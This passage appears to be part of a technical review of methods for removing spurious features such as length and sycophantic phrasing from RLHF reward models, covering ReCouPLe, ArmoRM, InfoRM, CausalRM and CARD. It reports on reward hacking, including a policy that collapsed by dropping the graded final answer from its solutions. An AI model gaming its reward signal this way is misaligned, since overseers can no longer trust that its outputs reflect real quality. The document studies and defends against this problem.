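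At ρ = 1.0, as in the original HH data, all three models did little better than guessing on inconsistent cases, and the plain single-head model did best. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expected this, because a head cannot learn to judge the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts from data in which no rater did so. Lowering ρ to 0.9, which makes 3,000 of the 30,000 comparisons mismatched, raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than the adversary added at any ρ.

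A similar problem appeared in a second experiment, where qualities of the answers themselves were correlated. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction following. A simulated rater chose between answers by giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following three quarters, and an ordinary reward model was trained on those choices. As the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two qualities favoured different answers, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

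If the score gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which the two qualities disagree is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π.

The two qualities favor different answers in 50% of pairs when their correlation is zero, 28% when it is 0.63 (the correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback) and 14% when it is 0.9. These pairs show how much each quality counts, so a team that sought them out could need fewer labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend changing how developers collect data, for example by generating two answers that differ in only one respect. Their experiments measure accuracy on fixed comparisons and do not train a policy.

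### A written reason as a direction

An objective label applies to every comparison a rater makes under one instruction, whereas a written reason can differ for each comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which uses written reasons to train rewards for simulated robots. The rater compares two trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) instead of two chat answers.

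A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns a trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length, and the reward is the dot product

r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ.

ReCouPLe then splits φ(τ) into a part along the reason and a part orthogonal to it:

φ_along = ((φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²) · ψ and φ_orth = φ − φ_along.

The dot product of each part with θ is that part's share of the reward. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose θ = (2, 1), ψ = (1, 1), and the rater preferred trajectory A to trajectory B.

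| Trajectory | Embedding | Part along the reason | Orthogonal part | Reward along the reason | Orthogonal reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

A leads by 3 points, and the stated reason accounts for only half of that. Call A's lead along the reason p and its orthogonal lead q, so that both are 1.5 here. ReCouPLe's main loss term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the reason's part alone, −log σ(p), which is 0.20 in this example. A second term, which comes in two versions, controls q:

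- The equality constraint adds q², so it penalises any orthogonal difference between the two trajectories.
- The inequality constraint adds −log σ(p − q) − log σ(p + q). The first part rewards a lead along the reason that exceeds the orthogonal one, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

For any fixed p, the inequality version is also lowest at q = 0, so both versions push the orthogonal rewards together, but with different strength. When q is 1.5, the equality penalty is 2.25 whatever p is, while the inequality loss is 0.34 above its minimum when p is 1.5 and only 0.02 above it when p is 5. Once the reason explains most of the preference, the inequality version barely penalizes other differences, so Hwang and colleagues recommend it for data with many possible reasons. They recommend the equality version for data in which a few reasons recur and little else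 varies.

A third term penalises the model if the reason's share of the reward, |r_along| / (|r_along| + |r_orth|), rises above a set limit. For trajectory A that share is 6/7. The term keeps the network from moving the whole reward onto the reason's direction. ReCouPLe keeps the orthogonal part, whereas ODIN discards its length head. New trajectories come without reasons, so the finished model scores them with the total reward.

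The split also depends on the frozen language model. The reward along the reason equals (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖². If the embeddings of the reason and the task description were perpendicular, ψ · θ would be zero, and so would this reward for every trajectory. A true but unusual reason could therefore have little effect.

### What the robot experiments found

In the first set of tasks, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes on a table. In training, that cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and blue when the task was to place it in a bin. Every preference came with the same reason, that the cube was larger. The test swapped the colours, so a model that had learned to reward colour would choose the wrong cube.

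Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on one task and on two tasks together. Another baseline used the same reasons but, instead of splitting the reward, added a loss for ranking the two trajectories by φ · ψ. The table gives accuracy after the colour swap, for models trained on two tasks unless marked otherwise. The image version replaced the place task with a push task, in which the larger cube was also blue during training.

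| Method | Pick, from state data | Place, from state data | Pick, from images | Push, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Reasons without a split | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |

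The paper claims up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy under distribution shift, which matches the rise from 54.0% to 82.0% on the pick task. Against the Bradley-Terry model that also saw both tasks, the ratio is 1.37. Adding the reasons alone did little for the models that read state data, so most of that gain comes from the split. Removing the constraint on the orthogonal part lowered ReCouPLe's average accuracy after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%. With four training tasks, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. On a pull task, the equality version reached 86.0%, below the 90.7% of ordinary multi-task training.

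The reasons may not account for all of ReCouPLe's improvement. The encoder learns where to put each feature, and nothing in the loss prevents it from placing redness along the direction for "the cube is larger". If the larger cube were red in every task, such an encoder could fit the training data perfectly. It could not do so in these experiments because the same reason also applied to blue cubes. An ordinary multi-task model is freer to reward red in one task and blue in another, since each task has its own θ. ReCouPLe therefore benefits from sharing a reason across tasks in which the spurious feature reverses, and length in chat data might not reverse this way.

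The second set of tasks tested transfer. The team trained on two pushing tasks and on picking up a puck and carrying it past a wall, then tested on picking and placing without a wall. Ordinary multi-task training ranked 54.7% of the new task's pairs correctly, compared with 66.3% for the equality version and 62.7% for the inequality version. Each task had only 100 test pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

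The other main claim is that policies trained with these rewards perform up to twice as well as the baselines on new tasks. These policies learned through offline reinforcement learning, using recorded trajectories that the reward model had scored. Across the models in this second set, reward accuracy after a shift had a correlation of 0.92 with policy success. But an offline policy does not try new behaviour during training, so it has less opportunity to encounter errors in the reward than a chat policy trained with PPO. The experiments do not show how well the split would hold up under PPO.

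### The cost and reliability of the extra labels

Objective labels can cost almost nothing when a team tells one group of raters to judge helpfulness and another to judge harmlessness, because the team already knows which objective applies. Having raters judge prompts outside their usual objective costs more, but the HH results suggest it is essential. When ordinary users choose between answers, nobody records their objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose asking users for reasons or inferring their aims from context.

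Writing a reason takes longer than clicking, but ReCouPLe may not need many reasons. When only about 250 of the 1,000 pairs per task had one, the equality version still reached 78.3% on the pick task after the colour swap. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%. This is an easy case, though, because the same reason was correct for every pair. If reasons varied from pair to pair, a missing one would be harder to make up for.

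The reasons in these experiments are also all synthetic. In the transfer tasks, a program calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the winner and sampled a reason accordingly. If three components favoured the winner by 2, 1 and 0 points, it would name them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This imitates a rater who sometimes gives a secondary reason, but not one who is wrong about why they chose an answer. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly.

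The errors in raters' reasons may also correlate with the features that developers want to remove. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates properties of chat answers to the qualities raters said they perceived. Raters tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, with a coefficient of 0.09, while the coefficient for a measure of information density was only 0.01. They also tended to perceive answers with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations are modest, but they matter for a method like ReCouPLe. If raters write "more informative" partly because an answer is long, training will place length along the reason's direction, where neither constraint removes it.

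Collecting a separate score for each attribute has the same problem. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a preference head and attribute heads on one backbone, and its theory assumes that errors in the preference labels and the attribute scores are positively correlated. Where this holds, the attribute scores are not an independent check on the preferences.

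Raters also agree much less on some attributes than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) reports the reliability of a single annotator's ratings, judged against the other annotators' ratings, in HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated on five attributes. Reliability was 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness, but 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. For complexity, 64% of the variation in ratings lay between prompts, so those ratings reflect the question more than they reflect which answer is preferable.

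### Do named heads measure what their names say?

Some reward models already have heads named after attributes. The best-documented is ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). It has 19 linear heads for attributes including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, each trained to predict human or machine ratings from one of eight datasets. The heads sit on a frozen backbone taken from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and a gating network weights them according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model.

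Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads correlated strongly with the verbosity head. The gate's weights cannot be negative, so the combined score would have inherited this preference for long answers. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score,

r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity,

and choose each λ_i so that the rank correlation between the result and verbosity is zero across UltraFeedback. Like ODIN's length term, this can miss a preference for length within a prompt, and the zero correlation need not hold on other data. The correction also relies on predicted verbosity ratings, which are less objective than a token count.

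In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the directions that represent helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity within ArmoRM and within a Skywork model that has a single score. The cosines between these directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model. ArmoRM's attributes therefore overlap a good deal, and some are almost indistinguishable.

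Nadaf also listed the ten layer components that contributed most to the score for each attribute. The lists for different attributes overlapped by 50% to 58% on average in ArmoRM and 88% in the Skywork model, which suggests that ArmoRM specialises somewhat. But in a small test with one pair per attribute, a component's contribution did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf altered that component. The lists therefore don't establish that different parts of the network produce the different scores.

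The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* audited all 19 ArmoRM heads more directly. Only one head predicted human judgements better than chance on HH comparisons, while 17 or 18 did on RewardBench and HelpSteer2. If the post used the usual 5% threshold, about one head in 19 would pass by luck, so the HH result shows no detectable signal. The post is weak evidence because it has not been peer-reviewed and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

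Even the better results do not show that the heads' names are accurate. A head called "honesty" could predict people's choices because it measures general quality or length. To test the name, an audit would have to check whether the honesty head predicts honesty ratings better than the other 18 heads do among answers of similar length and overall quality.

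## Splitting the hidden representation when the bias has no name

ODIN requires a token count, and the methods in the previous section require raters to record an objective or a reason. But developers often don't know in advance which spurious feature a policy will exploit, so some teams try to split the network's internal representation into a part that matters for preference and a remainder, without naming the bias. Preference labels alone don't determine this split, so the result depends on what else goes into the training.

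### Compression without a split

InfoRM makes a useful comparison because it leaves the representation in one piece and only compresses it. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put an information bottleneck between the language model and the score. For each answer, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of a short vector. It then draws each entry at random from that normal distribution, and a small network turns the noisy vector into a score. The loss is

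Bradley-Terry loss + β · KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ),

with the KL term summed over all entries and both answers. For one entry, the KL term equals

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because the entry is then noise that carries no information about the answer. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3, which adds 0.23 to the loss when β = 0.1. Keeping such an entry lowers the total loss only if it reduces the loss from predicting raters' choices by more than 0.23.

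Compression removes features that do not predict preference, but spurious features do predict it. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, length alone lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by about 0.02, as much as a measure of quality that picks the winner 60% of the time. Compression drops weak predictors before strong ones, whether or not they are spurious, so it should help most against features that fit the labels by accident.

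The experiments with simulated labels fit that expectation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels, and the team flipped 25% of them. When the team trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the simulated rater's score eventually fell while the reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising. As in the early ensemble study, simulated labels provide little evidence about biases that real raters share.

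With human preference data, GPT-4 rated the InfoRM policy's responses better than those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model on 54.5% of helpfulness prompts and worse on 12.0%. Against a policy trained with a reward-model ensemble, the figures were 43.1% and 23.8%.

Miao and colleagues also noticed that the compressed vectors of reward-hacked answers lay far from those of the starting policy's answers. GPT-4 had identified the hacked answers from a list of signs, such as repetition, excessive caution and straying from the request. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this observation into a penalty. They measure how far an answer's vector s lies from the starting policy's answers, which have mean m and covariance Σ, by

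D(s) = √( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) ),

and train the policy on r − γ · D. This counts distance in standard deviations, so a small step in a direction in which ordinary answers hardly vary costs a lot. The penalty does not need a name for the bias either. It would also discourage a good answer of a kind that the starting policy never wrote, although most of the answers that GPT-4 did not flag stayed close to the starting ones.

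The InfoRM results suggest that compression alone is not always enough. With Qwen2.5-7B, the InfoRM policy beat one trained with an ordinary reward model on 71.1% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.4%. But when the ordinary policy was trained with the usual KL penalty and the InfoRM policy was not, InfoRM won on only 29.7% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 37.8%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM raised its wins to 33.9% and reduced its losses to 27.1%.

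### CausalRM's two vectors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by splitting the hidden representation in two. Their reward model, CausalRM, takes the backbone's vector h for the last token of the answer and uses separate linear maps to turn it into two noisy vectors of the kind InfoRM uses. The first, z_kept, has 128 entries and is meant to hold what determines preference. The second, z_rest, has 512 entries and is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style.

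The score is a weighted sum of the entries of z_kept, so z_rest cannot affect it directly. Once training is over, the model uses the means instead of random draws. The full loss is

L_pref + 0.001 · (KL_kept + KL_rest) + 0.001 · L_rec − 0.05 · L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss on the score, and the two KL terms compress the two vectors as in InfoRM. L_rec is the squared error of a linear decoder that rebuilds h from both vectors together. L_rec keeps the network from discarding most of the information in h to satisfy the other terms.

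L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a linear head trained to predict from z_rest alone which answer the rater chose. Gradient reversal, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied to objective labels, trains the encoder and the backbone to make this prediction fail.

A split like this can fail by putting real quality in z_rest, where the score loses it, or spurious features in z_kept, where the policy can exploit them. The adversary helps prevent only the loss of quality. Length predicts raters' choices, so the adversary will use any length information in z_rest, and the encoder is therefore trained to remove it. The reconstruction term rewards keeping that information somewhere, which leaves only z_kept, and the preference loss also rewards having it there. Only the compression of z_kept counteracts this, and as in InfoRM, it does not distinguish length from quality.

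The team's test for sycophancy shows how strong these incentives can be. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training pairs. If they chose independently which answers got the phrase, 64% of pairs had it only on the preferred answer and 4% only on the rejected one. An adversary that detects the phrase could then reach a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Every term that uses the labels therefore favours moving the phrase out of z_rest and into z_kept.

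Yet CausalRM hardly used it, as the results below show. The reason is not clear from the loss. The reversed gradient also changes the backbone, whose output is used to compute both vectors, so it might make the phrase harder to detect in either one. But the reversed gradient has only a twentieth of the weight of the preference loss, which favors keeping the phrase detectable.

### Accuracy and policy training

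Yang and colleagues trained reward models with 7-billion-parameter backbones on mathematics, where a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one, and on the HH dialogues. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, InfoRM, and GoalRM, which trains the representation with a contrastive loss that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. For mathematics, they then trained policies with PPO and measured how often the final answer was correct. The table gives averages over test sets from the same source as the training data and over test sets from other sources.

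| Reward model | Ranking, maths: same source | Ranking, maths: other sources | Ranking, dialogue: same source | Ranking, dialogue: other sources | Policy, maths: same source | Policy, maths: other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
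| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy answered 66.9% and 80.0% of the mathematics problems correctly. Training with CausalRM raised these scores by 7 to 10 points, a little over a point more than GoalRM did. InfoRM ranked fixed pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model did, but the policy trained with it collapsed. InfoRM's accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore did not predict what happened under optimisation.

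The team traced the collapse to format. The InfoRM policy increasingly wrote truncated solutions without the boxed final answer that the grader checks. Another of their tests suggests why the policy could do this. They replaced only the boxed answer in a correct solution with a wrong one and checked whether the score fell. They also made the opposite change and checked whether the score rose.

| Reward model | Score falls when the answer becomes wrong | Score rises when the answer becomes correct |
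|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

If the final answer has so little effect on the InfoRM score, a policy loses little by leaving it out. Strong compression could cause the small effect, because a boxed number is a tiny part of a long solution. Yang's team gave InfoRM its developers' recommended compression weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's. The developers had tested that weight on dialogue and summaries, where one number seldom decides which answer is better.

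In dialogue, InfoRM did not collapse. With the language model Qwen3-Max as judge, the CausalRM policy beat the InfoRM policy on 45.5% of HH prompts and lost on 16.9%. It beat the GoalRM policy on 42.3% and lost on 16.1%, and it beat the ordinary reward model's policy on 54.8% and lost on 12.1%. Two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5, also favoured CausalRM on average in every comparison.

The size of the lead is less certain. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 17.2 to 27.7 points for wins minus losses against the ordinary reward model, pooled over six test sets. But in its results table, that margin ranges from 28.2 to 44.1 points across the six sets, so the interval and the table cannot both describe the same data.

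### Length and the added phrase

Yang and colleagues tested for length bias by grouping the correct solutions from the mathematics test data by length and averaging the normalised score in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for the version without a split. The baselines tended to give longer solutions lower scores, whereas most work on reward models reports the opposite bias.

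The team also tested a method that uses information about the bias, a penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) that makes the model behave similarly across groups of answers with different lengths. Its standard deviation was 0.09, higher than CausalRM's, even though CausalRM used no information about length.

However, this test compares solutions to different problems, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. The averages can hide a preference for length within each problem, as with the flat curves in the section on second models. A test with padded and unpadded versions of the same solution, like the one Fein and colleagues used, would reveal that preference.

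The team put the added phrase on preferred and rejected test answers alike, with 30% probability, so it no longer predicted the label. The table shows accuracy on these altered tests and, in brackets, the change from the same type of reward model trained and tested on unaltered data.

| Reward model | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
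| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

If the team altered the two answers in each pair independently, 42% of test pairs have the phrase in only one answer. A reward model that ranked those pairs by the phrase alone would be right half the time. That would lower an ordinary model's accuracy by about 9 points, but the actual drop was 11.4. CausalRM's drop of 1.7 points would correspond to ranking about a fifth of those pairs by the phrase alone.

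The phrase used in the paper's sycophancy test is a fixed string that does not agree with anything the user has said. A model can learn to ignore that string and still favour answers that endorse a user's mistake, the behaviour Fein and colleagues measured.

### What the split adds

InfoRM already reduced the drop on the same-source tests from 11.4 to 4.0 points, so most of the protection against the added phrase came from compression. To find out what the rest of CausalRM contributes, Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time. The table gives ranking accuracy on mathematics and on the dialogue tests with the added phrase.

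| Version | Maths: same source | Maths: other sources | Phrase test: same source | Phrase test: other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| No split | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| Split, no adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| Split, no reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| Split, z_rest not compressed | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% | 59.0% |

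The figures for the version without a split match the InfoRM baseline in every column, so it looks like the same model, trained with a compression weight a hundred times CausalRM's. If so, the comparison changes both the split and the compression weight.

With the split but no adversary, the model scored within about a point of InfoRM in every column, and its scores varied with length almost as much (0.13 compared with 0.14). Splitting the representation therefore had almost no effect by itself, and the gain appeared only with the adversary. This is surprising because adversarial training rewards keeping features that predict the label, including spurious ones, out of the part that the score ignores.

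The last row of the table is just as odd, because leaving z_rest uncompressed lowered performance on mathematics from the same source by 6 points, even though z_rest is not used to compute the score. The effect can only come through the backbone or the reconstruction term, which both vectors share. CausalRM may work partly by regularising the backbone, in which case its success would not show that the two vectors contain what their names suggest.

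The team did not directly test what z_rest contains. The adversary's final loss would show whether its linear head could still predict the label from z_rest, but a newly trained nonlinear network might predict it better. Neither would show that z_rest contains length or the added phrase. To test that, the team could train small networks to predict each of these features from z_rest and from z_kept, and check that only the networks using z_rest succeed. The tests of the score are more relevant to a policy, and the one with edited answers is good evidence that z_kept captures correctness. But these tests cover only the features that the team thought to change, and the method is meant for biases that nobody has anticipated. The team also did not train policies with the reduced versions, so it is unknown whether the split or the weaker compression prevented the collapse on mathematics.

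### What the theorems promise

CausalRM includes a theorem that z_kept can recover the true preference-relevant factors, up to a reversible change of form. The theorem assumes that the data come from several environments, such as different sources of prompts, which differ only in their spurious features, and that the learned z_kept has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training uses no environments and has no term that would make this distribution the same across them. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a developer would want it to prove, and it does not show that minimising CausalRM's loss finds the right split.

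*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two results that are closer to a procedure. Both treat a prompt and its answer as generated by hidden factors, some of them spurious. The aim is to recover the non-spurious factors as a group. The learned vector may mix these factors with one another, but it must contain all their information and nothing from the spurious ones.

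The first theorem assumes that developers have a stand-in for the bias, such as answer length or a marker for a certain phrase. It defines the spurious factors as those that vary with the stand-in and the rest as those statistically independent of it. If text determines the factors uniquely, and the stand-in changes the spurious factors richly enough, then a model that reproduces the data distribution recovers the group of factors independent of the stand-in.

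This definition has the same drawback as ODIN's target of zero correlation. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is spurious under the theorem.

"Rich enough" is also a demanding condition. For every set of factor values whose definition involves a spurious factor, the stand-in must have two values under which that set has different probabilities. Ng and colleagues write that two values of the stand-in can suffice, but they don't in the following simple case. Suppose the stand-in records only whether an answer comes from a "short" or a "long" group. On some scale, length is normally distributed with mean 0 in the short group and mean 1 in the long group, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The chance that length falls between 0 and 1 is then 34% in both groups, so the condition fails.

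The failure matters in practice. In this example, the distance of length from 0.5 has the same distribution in both groups. Now suppose quality is unrelated to length, and the model learns the mixture

quality + 0.2 · |length − 0.5|

as its unbiased factor, with length itself as the spurious one. Together, the two still determine quality and length exactly, so the model can reproduce the text perfectly. The mixture is also fully independent of the stand-in. But a reward based on it changes with length. Sets like the one between 0 and 1 exist whenever the stand-in has finitely many values and the factors are continuous, which follows from a theorem of Lyapunov about the values that several probability distributions can take on the same set. A continuous stand-in, such as an exact length, can satisfy the condition.

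### Raters in place of a stand-in

The second theorem uses several raters instead of a stand-in. Each rater cares about some of the factors, and the theorem recovers the ones they all share. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, the shared factors are accuracy and clarity.

The factors that all raters share are the right ones only if every rater cares about every factor that matters and no spurious factor influences all of them. If the second rater also liked long answers, length would count as part of quality, and if a third rater ignored clarity, clarity would no longer count as part of it.

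The theorem also assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, and that there are at least as many raters with independent sets of weights as there are factors. The model must also use as few factors as possible for each rater. Ng's team formulate the theorem for a separate reward from each rater, so developers would at least need to know who made each choice.

Developers could check some of this on real preference data, for example by counting the raters and measuring how much they disagree. But they cannot confirm from the choices alone that no bias is common to all raters. Afrin and Shihab found the same limit for errors shared by a whole ensemble. The assumption that there is no common bias is doubtful for length, since a preference for longer answers recurs across the datasets in the earlier sections.

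In the version with a stand-in, developers can test whether the learned vector is independent of the stand-in, but the mixture above would pass that test. Nobody observes the true factors, so developers cannot test whether those factors are independent of the stand-in.

### Training the split before the reward

Ng's team built and tested their method, CARD, only for biases with a known stand-in. For a bias without a name, they proved a result under strong assumptions but have not tested it on data.

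CARD first learns the split without any preference labels. BERT, a small text encoder from 2018, reads the prompt and answer, and two small networks turn its output into a vector Z_C for the unbiased factors and a vector Z_S for the spurious ones. A decoder based on GPT-2 tries to reproduce the text from both. The loss, written here for a text T and a stand-in S, is

reconstruction loss + 0.1 · KL( q(Z | T) ‖ p(Z | S) ) + 3 · HSIC(Z_C, S).

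Here q is the encoder's distribution over both vectors, and p is a learned prior that can shift Z_S, but not Z_C, when the stand-in changes. This encourages the network to put whatever varies with the stand-in into Z_S. HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) measures any kind of statistical dependence, so it can also detect the nonlinear relations that ODIN's correlation misses.

In a second stage, a network with two layers of 128 units is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to predict a score from Z_C alone. The split does not use the preference labels, so a spurious feature cannot enter Z_C merely because it helps to predict those labels, as can happen in CausalRM.

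On artificial data with known factors and a two-valued stand-in, the learned and true unbiased factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Ng and colleagues attribute the gap to limited data and imperfect optimisation, but the two-valued stand-in could also contribute, for the reason given above.

They then tested two biases in text. For sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer, and added "Yes, you are right." so that in training it mostly accompanied correct answers. For concept bias, they used shoe reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. In training, all the positive reviews mentioned colour and all the negative ones mentioned size. The test sets weakened or reversed these associations to different degrees, and the table gives accuracy on the worst of them. CRM is the reward model from *Beyond Reward Hacking*,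 and it also requires the bias to be specified.

| Reward model | Sycophancy, worst case | Concept bias, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The ordinary reward model did much worse than chance on the reviews, so it had learned to rely on colour and size. CARD stayed above chance on both tasks, though not by much. On the sycophancy task, its accuracy was always within 0.05 of a model trained on data without the added phrase, so even that model reached at most about 0.68 where CARD reached 0.63. All of these models are small networks on BERT embeddings, far weaker than the reward models developers now use, and the team did not optimise a policy against any of them.

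Another experiment comes close to testing what the second vector holds. On the shoe reviews, the team trained reward models on Z_C, Z_S and both. They measured reliance on the concept with a score where zero means no bias.

| Input to the reward model | Worst-case accuracy | Average concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Z_C | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Z_S | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Removing Z_S cut the concept bias by almost two thirds, so the split separated much of the spurious signal. But the removal raised worst-case accuracy by only 5 points. CARD already had the other 24 points of its lead over the ordinary reward model when it used both vectors, so those points came from replacing the BERT embeddings with the new representation.

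Z_S does not seem to be purely spurious either. A model that judged reviews only by whether they mentioned colour or size would be wrong almost every time once the association was fully reversed, but the model trained on Z_S still reached 0.53 in its worst case. This suggests Z_S also held some information about whether the review was positive.

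## What other teams found when they tested the length and quality split

ODIN, FiMi-RM and CARD all aim for a score that does not depend on length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) question that aim in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, arguing that people want long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, so a reward model that always ignores length will misjudge some answers. To test this, they used Vicuna-7B as the base model and trained ODIN and several alternatives on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-domain questions.

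### ODIN on WebGPT

One alternative, length balancing from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), keeps an ordinary single-head reward model and changes only the training data. It balances the pairs so that the longer answer is preferred half the time within each 10-token range of length differences. Another, the team's own ALBM, adds a third head to ODIN's two.

Bu and colleagues labeled each test pair "length-neutral" if the shorter answer won and "length-sensitive" otherwise. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, which imply that raters chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs.

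| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Error rate, chosen answer longer | Error rate, chosen answer shorter | Rank correlation with length | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 | 74% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 | 60% |

ODIN's accuracy was 4.3 points below the ordinary reward model's and slightly below the 59% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. On pairs where the preferred answer was longer, its error rate was 2.3 times the ordinary model's.

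That higher error rate is weak evidence for the argument about prompts, because the team sorted the pairs by which answer won rather than by what the prompt asked for. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to make more errors where the longer answer won and fewer where the shorter one did. ODIN's error rate rose by 26 points where the longer answer won and fell by 25 where the shorter one did. Overall accuracy dropped because the longer answer won more often. Length therefore helped predict these labels, and ODIN's quality head could no longer use it. Either the longer answers were better or the raters liked length for its own sake, and we can't tell which from accuracy on the raters' own labels.

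The results show that ODIN can remove too much of the preference for length as well as too little. In the tests by Chen and colleagues and in the FiMi-RM comparison, the quality head picked the longer answer more often than the raters did. On WebGPT, it picked the longer answer much less often than they did. The length term does not directly control how often the head picks the longer answer. ALBM's correlation with length is even closer to zero than ODIN's, yet ALBM picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs.

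### When a prompt calls for detail

The right treatment of length depends on the prompt. Suppose a user writes, "Explain to me like I'm five why the sky is blue." The first answer says in 20 words that air scatters blue light more than red. The second adds a comparison with something a child knows and is 100 words long. The third also adds an experiment to try at home and is 180 words long. If each addition makes the answer better, the longest answer is the best and the shortest is the worst. Scores that rank the three answers correctly must then correlate positively with length, so a reward head whose scores don't correlate with length across these answers can't rank them correctly.

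Another user asks what makes garlic spicy, which is close to one of the team's examples of a question that needs only a direct reply. A correct answer names allicin, a sulphur compound that forms when someone crushes the clove. Suppose two answers are correct and two are wrong, and each pair has one 15-word answer and one 90-word answer. A score that depends only on correctness has zero correlation with length and ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones, so a head can ignore length on this prompt without ranking the answers less accurately.

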